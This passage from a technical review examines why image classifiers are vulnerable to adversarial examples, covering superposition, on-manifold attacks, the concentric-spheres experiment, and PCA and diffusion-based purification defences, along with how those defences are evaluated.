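Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. They varied how many features were active at a time in the data, because networks pack in more features when fewer are active. Across 30 networks, vulnerability to attack rose with the number of features per dimension. The correlation was about 0.99 for attacks aimed at individual features. With a one-step gradient attack, vulnerability dropped temporarily when the features formed opposite pairs, so it also depends on how the features are arranged.

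Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In a pair of networks Gorton and Lewis compared, average interference was about twice as large in the non-robust network as in the robust one.

They then examined 18-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately in the more robust networks, which the researchers interpret as a sign of less superposition. They say they have no other hypothesis, but a robust network may also discard fine detail, which would make its activity simpler and easier to reconstruct whether or not the features interfere.

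Attacks also activated more dictionary features. In the last stage of the ResNet, an average of 126 features were active on clean images, 128 after a one-step attack and 351 after a multi-step attack. This fits the interference account, although images that are unusual in other ways might also activate extra features.

The clearest evidence that packing alone can create vulnerability comes from Stevinson and colleagues, who used a task like the four-class example, in which the correct class after an attack is always known. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples. Any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct one. With a narrower layer, attacks succeeded, and robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes per dimension grew.

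They also compared the attacks with the direction their theory predicts and found cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an exact match. This is weaker evidence for superposition. The predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and a gradient attack on a linear network would follow that gradient with or without superposition.

The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks, which is the main open problem for the dimpled manifold model. When the features in the data were independent, different networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred.

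### When compression should help and when it should hurt

When a hidden layer has more dimensions than the task has useful features, narrowing it can remove label-irrelevant variation without forcing the useful features to share dimensions. This is the situation in the theorem on multi-index models, where the label depends on only a few input directions. Once the layer has fewer dimensions than useful features, the features have to share dimensions and interfere with each other more. If this account is right, robustness should first rise and then fall as the layer narrows.

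The turning point depends on what the layer must preserve. A classifier with ten classes needs only the differences between ten scores, so nine dimensions are enough for its last hidden layer. Earlier layers must preserve all the features that later layers use, and nobody knows how many features that is for photographs. Narrowing a later layer also leaves the frozen first-layer weights in place.

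Weight decay may both help and hurt robustness. It shrinks weights that training would otherwise leave unchanged, which makes networks more robust to perturbations in directions outside the data. But Stevinson and colleagues found that strong weight decay also compresses the representations of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. As they increased it, the number of principal components needed for 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the last layer's interference pattern and the attacks' effect on uninvolved classes rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The largest jump, from 0.40 to 0.68, came as the number of components fell from ten to nine, about where there start to be too few dimensions for ten classes.

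That correlation describes the form of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed, so how much robustness is lost is unknown. In vision transformers with a deliberately narrow last layer, the correlation reached 0.89 when that layer had two dimensions for ten classes, but clean accuracy had fallen from 89% to 59%.

Adversarial training appears to avoid crowding by representing fewer features. It lowered the effective rank of the weights in Langenberg and colleagues' networks and the number of features per dimension in Gorton and Lewis's. If both happen in the same network, the number of features must fall faster than the number of dimensions. Some of the lost features would have helped predict the label, which would help explain why adversarially trained networks are often less accurate on clean images.

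## Attacks along the data surface, and projecting inputs onto it

If a network ignored every direction off the data surface, so that f(x) = f(P(x)) everywhere near the data, moving an image off the surface would not change the network's output. An attacker could then succeed only where the network misclassifies points on the surface.

If an attacker moves a data point x by at most ε, the altered input is within ε of the surface, so projecting it onto the surface moves it by at most another ε. The projected point is therefore within 2ε of x, and the attack can succeed only if the network makes an error on the surface within that distance. On a flat surface the limit is ε, because projecting onto a flat surface never increases the distance between two points. In the running example, ignoring the spare coordinates raises the length of the shortest successful attack from 0.316 to 1, which is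 the distance along the data.

The benefit of ignoring off-manifold directions thus depends on how many errors a network makes on the data surface and how close those errors are to typical data points. Researchers have searched for these errors directly. They have also tried to make networks ignore off-manifold directions by projecting each input onto the surface before classifying it.

### Building attacks on the surface

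*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) defines an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered version of x that lies on the data surface and that the network misclassifies, even though the original label is still the most probable one. The last condition excludes changes that turn a 5 into a 6.

To search for such examples, one needs a way to move along the surface. Stutz and colleagues created a dataset, FONTS, for which this is easy. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. A known function, dec, turns a list z of these settings into an image, so an attacker can search for a small change ζ to the settings that maximises the network's loss on

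dec(z + ζ), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3.

Every image in this search belongs to the dataset. For handwritten characters (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces (CelebA), nobody knows the function, so Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative network for each class to approximate it. Like an autoencoder, each network turns an image into a few numbers, called its latent code, and back again. Because each network is trained on only one class, changing the code should not change the class.

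The attacks succeeded on every dataset, but on-manifold examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The on-manifold changes removed details such as the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, whereas ordinary adversarial changes added noise.

Ordinary adversarial examples left the surface almost at a right angle. On FONTS, the nearest point on the surface to an adversarial example was nearly always the original image. But almost any perturbation would do this. With the font and letter fixed, the surface has six dimensions out of 784, so a random step has on average less than 1% of its squared length along the surface. The result confirms that ordinary attacks leave the surface, but it doesn't show that networks are more sensitive in directions off the surface than in others.

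### More data removes only one kind of vulnerability

Stutz and colleagues trained networks on sets of 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. They conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially the same as generalisation, the ability to classify new data correctly.

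The theory of frozen weights predicts this pattern. More images from the same surface give the network more information about the function on the surface, but they do not change the weights for zero-variance directions.

Training with on-manifold adversarial examples lowered test error considerably on FONTS, especially with few training images. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) reports a similar benefit for detectors of AI-generated images, where on-manifold examples improved generalisation more than adversarial examples made by changing pixels.

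### Two attacks and two kinds of adversarial training

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, asked whether adversarial training protects against both pixel attacks and latent attacks, which change the code of a generative model. They trained some networks normally and others on pixel attacks, latent attacks or both. The table gives accuracy under multi-step pixel attacks, then under multi-step latent attacks.

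| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9% / 10.7% | 5.4% / 3.4% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| On pixel attacks | 95.5% / 15.5% | 50.2% / 8.5% | 38.9% / 7.2% |
| On latent attacks | 2.1% / 96.8% | 3.2% / 26.7% | 0.0% / 27.5% |
| On both | 95.7% / 96.0% | 49.8% / 28.5% | 37.9% / 20.5% |

Training on either kind of attack gave little or no protection against the other. Training on both protected against both, with almost no loss of robustness to pixel attacks.

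Xiao and colleagues also conclude that on-manifold attacks are more powerful. The table doesn't establish this, because the two attacks have different budgets. On CIFAR-10, for example, the pixel attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255, while the latent attack could change the code by up to 0.1. The researchers chose the latent budgets by the quality of the generated images, and note that the resulting change in pixels can be large.

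Their second experiment avoids this problem by giving both attacks the same ℓ2 limit. One attack can change a CIFAR-10 image only along the 500 directions in which images of its class vary most, and the other only along the 500 in which they vary least. An ordinarily trained network kept 12% accuracy under the high-variance attack and 22% under the low-variance one, compared with 5% when the attack could use all 3,072 directions. The high-variance attack was somewhat more effective, but both fooled the network on most images.

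This is compatible with Shamir and colleagues' finding that on-manifold attacks on CIFAR-10 must be about six times as long as off-manifold ones. Their estimated surface had 128 dimensions, so the off-manifold attack could use 23 times as many directions as the on-manifold one, whereas Xiao and colleagues compare equal numbers of directions.

The evidence is less clear for adversarially trained networks. Xiao and colleagues claim that high-variance attacks are again stronger, but the accuracies in their text are 66% under the high-variance attack and 59% under the low-variance one, which would make the low-variance attack stronger. They also give an accuracy of 73% under an unrestricted attack. If the attacks were of equal size and each found the best perturbation, the unrestricted attack would lower accuracy at least as much as either restricted one, so at least one of these numbers is probably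 wrong.

### Why adversarial training favours the off-manifold directions

Xiao and colleagues explain the table with a model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud. The classifier estimates the clouds' mean μ and the variance λ in each principal direction, and gives that direction a weight of μ/λ. Adversarial training has the same effect as overestimating each variance by a factor of

1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ)),

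where L is smaller for larger attacks. With L = 1, the factor is 1.02 for a direction with variance 100 and about 110 for one with variance 0.01. Training on ordinary attacks therefore divides the weight on the low-variance direction by 110 and hardly changes the weight on the high-variance one. An attack along the high-variance direction works almost as well as before.

The model is less helpful for latent attacks. If the data lie exactly on a flat surface, training on latent attacks multiplies all variances along it by the same factor. This divides all weights by the same number and leaves every decision unchanged, so the model can't explain the large gains in the table.

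### How far the results depend on the estimated surface

An image from a generative model may not lie on the real data surface. In the work of Stutz and colleagues, some generated letters were visibly malformed, and most on-manifold examples for CelebA were not very realistic. The benefit of on-manifold training also shrank as the surface became harder to approximate. It was large on FONTS, significant on EMNIST, and small on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. On Fashion-MNIST, replacing the generative model with known transformations, such as rotation and scaling, restored the benefit.

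Xiao and colleagues' results were uneven in the same way. Replacing ordinary training with training on latent attacks raised their networks' clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.7% to 78.1% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 91.8% to 78.9%.

Distances in the latent code are unreliable too. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) moved between images in a straight line through the latent space of StyleGAN2, a widely used image generator. The images along the way had warped shapes, deformed textures and ambiguous classes. So a small change in the code can change the image a lot or move it off the real data surface.

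The FONTS dataset provides the best evidence that errors on the data surface exist and that more data reduces them, because its surface is known exactly. For photographs, a successful latent attack may reveal such an error or only an unfamiliar flaw in the generator.

### Concentric spheres

Errors on the data surface can be extremely rare and still lie close to almost every data point. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (an earlier version is called *Adversarial Spheres*, 2018). Their network had to tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3.

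They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then searched for errors along the sphere, keeping the distance from the centre fixed so that the correct label could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors an average of 0.18 away. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

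The explanation is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. Each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.045 for n = 500. Suppose that the network's errors all lie in a cap around one pole and make up a share μ of the sphere. The cap's edge is then at a height of about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A typical point has a height near zero, so this is also roughly its distance from the cap. For an error rate of 1% it is only 0.10. Gilmer and colleagues prove that no other arrangement of the errors puts them further from the average point. Doubling the distance would require an error rate about 6,000 times lower. They trained 60 networks with three architectures, and the measured distances were all close to this limit.

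A simpler network shows how such errors arise. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

and it classifies both spheres perfectly if every α lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 values were outside this range, yet the network again made no errors on 20 million test points. A random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so the sum depends on the average α, which was about right. An attacker can concentrate the length in the few directions where α is wrong.

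With unlimited training data, every α fell in the correct range, so the errors are avoidable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a method based on distances between points gives a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data.

### What the spheres say about images

The spheres have a codimension of 1, and their only off-manifold direction, the radial one, determines the label. The experiment therefore tests the effect of high intrinsic dimension, not of irrelevant directions. The search found no errors when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions. Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of MNIST range from 7 to 152, so it's unclear whether images have enough dimensions for such errors to occur.

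The distance of 0.18 from an average point to the nearest error along the sphere is also less alarming given how close the two spheres are. The best boundary, halfway between them, is only 0.15 from each, so no classifier can withstand attacks larger than 0.15 on both classes.

Gilmer and colleagues compared the theory with MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from MNIST images. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance to its nearest error was only 1.3. Real networks are thus at least five times less robust than they could be at their error rates, so the on-manifold errors that a nonzero error rate makes unavoidable cannot fully explain their lack of robustness.

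*Distance Learner* (2022) placed low-dimensional spheres in spaces with many more dimensions, which is closer to how image data is structured, and also found adversarial examples despite perfect test accuracy. In this setup, attackers can move inputs in the extra directions as well.

The spheres also show the danger of ignoring the wrong directions. Gilmer and colleagues estimate that in 2,000 dimensions a classifier can ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have a negligible error rate, because the remaining coordinates contain a predictable share of a random point's length. But some points on the outer sphere have nearly all their length in the ignored coordinates, and the classifier assigns them to the inner sphere. These on-manifold errors occur only because the classifier ignores part of its input. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019)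 constructs such points.

### Projection with PCA

If training doesn't make a network ignore the off-manifold directions, one can remove them from the input. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) proposed doing this with PCA, keeping only the first k principal components of each image. The classifier then receives either those k values or a full-size image rebuilt from them.

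For a linear classifier, the effect is exact. Let Π be the matrix that projects onto the first k components. The output becomes

w·(Πx) = (Πw)·x,

so projecting the input is the same as deleting the part of the weight vector perpendicular to the subspace, which leaves every prediction on data in the subspace unchanged. A perturbation δ perpendicular to the subspace has Πδ = 0 and no effect of any size. In the running example, keeping one component deletes all 900 spare weights, whatever their values and however training produced them.

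The argument extends to any network f, because f(Πx) cannot depend on the components of x that the projection Π removes. If the gradient had no preferred direction and the projection left the outputs on images unchanged, keeping k of d components would make the shortest ℓ2 attack √(d/k) times as long. For MNIST, keeping 25 of the 784 components would make it 5.6 times as long.

According to *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), several studies around 2017 found that discarding low-variance principal components of the input forced attackers to use considerably larger perturbations. The defence did much worse in tests where the attacker knew about it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that PCA made a fully connected MNIST network more robust, but even with only 25 components the network was less robust than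 almost any unprotected convolutional network. PCA did not help convolutional networks.

PCA does not combine well with adversarial training either. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) built the projection into the input layer of adversarially trained networks. Clean and robust accuracy fell significantly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

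One reason is that a projection cannot move points further apart. If two classes differ partly in the discarded components, the projection brings them closer together and reduces the largest attack that any classifier could withstand. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) describes strong reduction as unsuitable for image classification, which needs detailed information, but suitable for deciding whether an image belongs to a single known class.

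### Projection with generative models

When the data surface is curved, projecting onto it requires a nonlinear map. Defense-GAN, an early method, uses a generative network G to remove perturbations before classification. It searches for the code z whose image G(z) is closest to the input, then classifies that image. If G produced exactly the images on the data surface, the result would be f(P(x)), which matches the definition of ignoring irrelevant directions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* notes that later work broke the defence with worst-case inputs from the generator's own surface.

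Most recent methods use diffusion models. The best-known, DiffPure, adds random noise to the input and then removes it in many small steps. The noise should mask the perturbation, and the denoising should recover a natural image.

A Gaussian example shows what denoising removes. Suppose the data have variance λ in some direction and we add noise with variance s². The denoiser with the smallest squared error multiplies the noisy value by

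λ/(λ + s²).

With s = 0.1, it keeps 99% of a component with standard deviation 1 and removes everything in a zero-variance direction. But it keeps only 1% of a component with standard deviation 0.01, whether or not that component helps predict the label. Adding less noise preserves more useful detail, but also more of the perturbation.

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purifying attacked CIFAR-10 images with diffusion models doesn't return the original images. The average ℓ2 distance from the clean image was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after. The purified images also looked less like the clean ones than the attacked images did.

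Much of that displacement comes from the random noise. When Yuezhang and Wei used the same noise for every input, a group of slightly different versions of an image shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. The compression mainly affects off-manifold changes and largely preserves on-manifold ones, so purification is a partial projection. If the classifier's sensitivity stayed the same, a fourfold compression would mean an attack needed a perturbation about four times as long.

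Purification also lowers accuracy and takes time. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that DiffPure's clean accuracy was 91.4% at a low noise level and 89.2% at a higher one. *ADBM* (2024) found that cutting the number of denoising steps from 100 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 90% to 69%, although a sampler that adds no random noise during denoising avoided this loss. *Keep It Real* (2025) estimates that diffusion models need about ten times as much computation as other generative models used for purification. This also makes thorough testing computationally demanding, so weak tests are common.

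### Current results under strong evaluation

Estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have fallen as the tests have improved. Yuezhang and Wei list these estimates for ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255.

| Evaluation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 70.6% |
| Two later evaluations with stronger attacks | 46.8% and 45.8% |
| Stronger attack, with the purifier's random noise fixed | 16.8% |

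Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, were among the first to question the original tests, which used attacks designed for adversarially trained networks. DiffPure reaches about 46%, well below the best adversarially trained networks at about 74%.

The last row, where the noise is fixed, shows how much robustness comes from removing perturbations and how much from unpredictability. A real purifier draws new noise for each input, and an attacker cannot know it in advance, so 46% is the better estimate of protection in practice. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that these methods rely on randomness and lack the ability to purify. That seems too strong given the measured compression, but on these numbers only about a third of the robustness remains without the randomness.

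Work from 2026 has not reversed the trend. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers, so high scores under AutoAttack alone are weak evidence that a new purifier is robust. *TARO* (2026) tested two standard purifiers on perturbations that resemble natural variation in images and have no fixed ℓp-norm limit. Both had 0.0% robust accuracy. The paper's own purifier did better, but independent tests are needed to confirm the gain.

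*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studies the same question on web-shop pages that AI agents read as images. Its purifier kept 87.5% accuracy against an attacker who did not know about the defence, compared with 90% on clean pages. Simpler defences did much worse when the attacker knew about them. With JPEG compression, for example, accuracy fell from 40% to 8%.

### Why projection has not worked better

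These failures don't necessarily refute the off-manifold explanation of adversarial examples, in which attacks work by moving inputs off the data surface. Even if that explanation is right, projecting an input back onto the surface should stop an attack only if the projection is accurate and the classifier makes no errors nearby on the surface.

The projections are far from accurate. A PCA subspace that holds 95% of CIFAR-10's variance has 216 dimensions, while distances between neighbouring images suggest an intrinsic dimension of 13 to 26. If that estimate is roughly right, about 190 of the directions that PCA keeps are off-manifold at any given image. Diffusion models leave about a quarter of a small perturbation in place. So experiments with these two methods have not tested what happens when a network ignores all the off-manifold directions of real images.

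An accurate projection may also be as hard to build as a robust classifier. Each class has its own surface, so finding the nearest point on the data surface includes deciding which class is nearest. Stutz and colleagues could project FONTS images because they supplied the correct letter and font. A defender doesn't have this information, so a generator used for projection could move an attacked image of a cat to the nearest image of a dog, which the classifier would then label as a dog.

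Discarding low-variance predictive directions explains the lost accuracy and why some classes end up closer together, but not why attacks still succeed on classes that remain well separated. Networks that learn to drop such directions also lose accuracy and class separation.

Even a perfect projection onto the data surface would not remove on-manifold errors. These errors may explain why purifiers do so badly against perturbations that resemble natural variation, since a good projection would leave such perturbations in place. They less convincingly explain the tiny perturbations that fool ordinary networks, because on FONTS, on-manifold examples were harder to find and became rarer with more data, while ordinary attacks kept succeeding.

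The poor estimate of the surface is thus the most likely main reason projection fails against small attacks, although nobody has measured the three contributions separately on photographs. FONTS could be used to test this directly, by projecting attacked letters onto the surfaces of all ten classes, without supplying the true class, and classifying the results. A letter that ended up on another class's surface would be a failure of projection, while one that ended up on its own class's surface but was still misclassified would be an on-manifold error.
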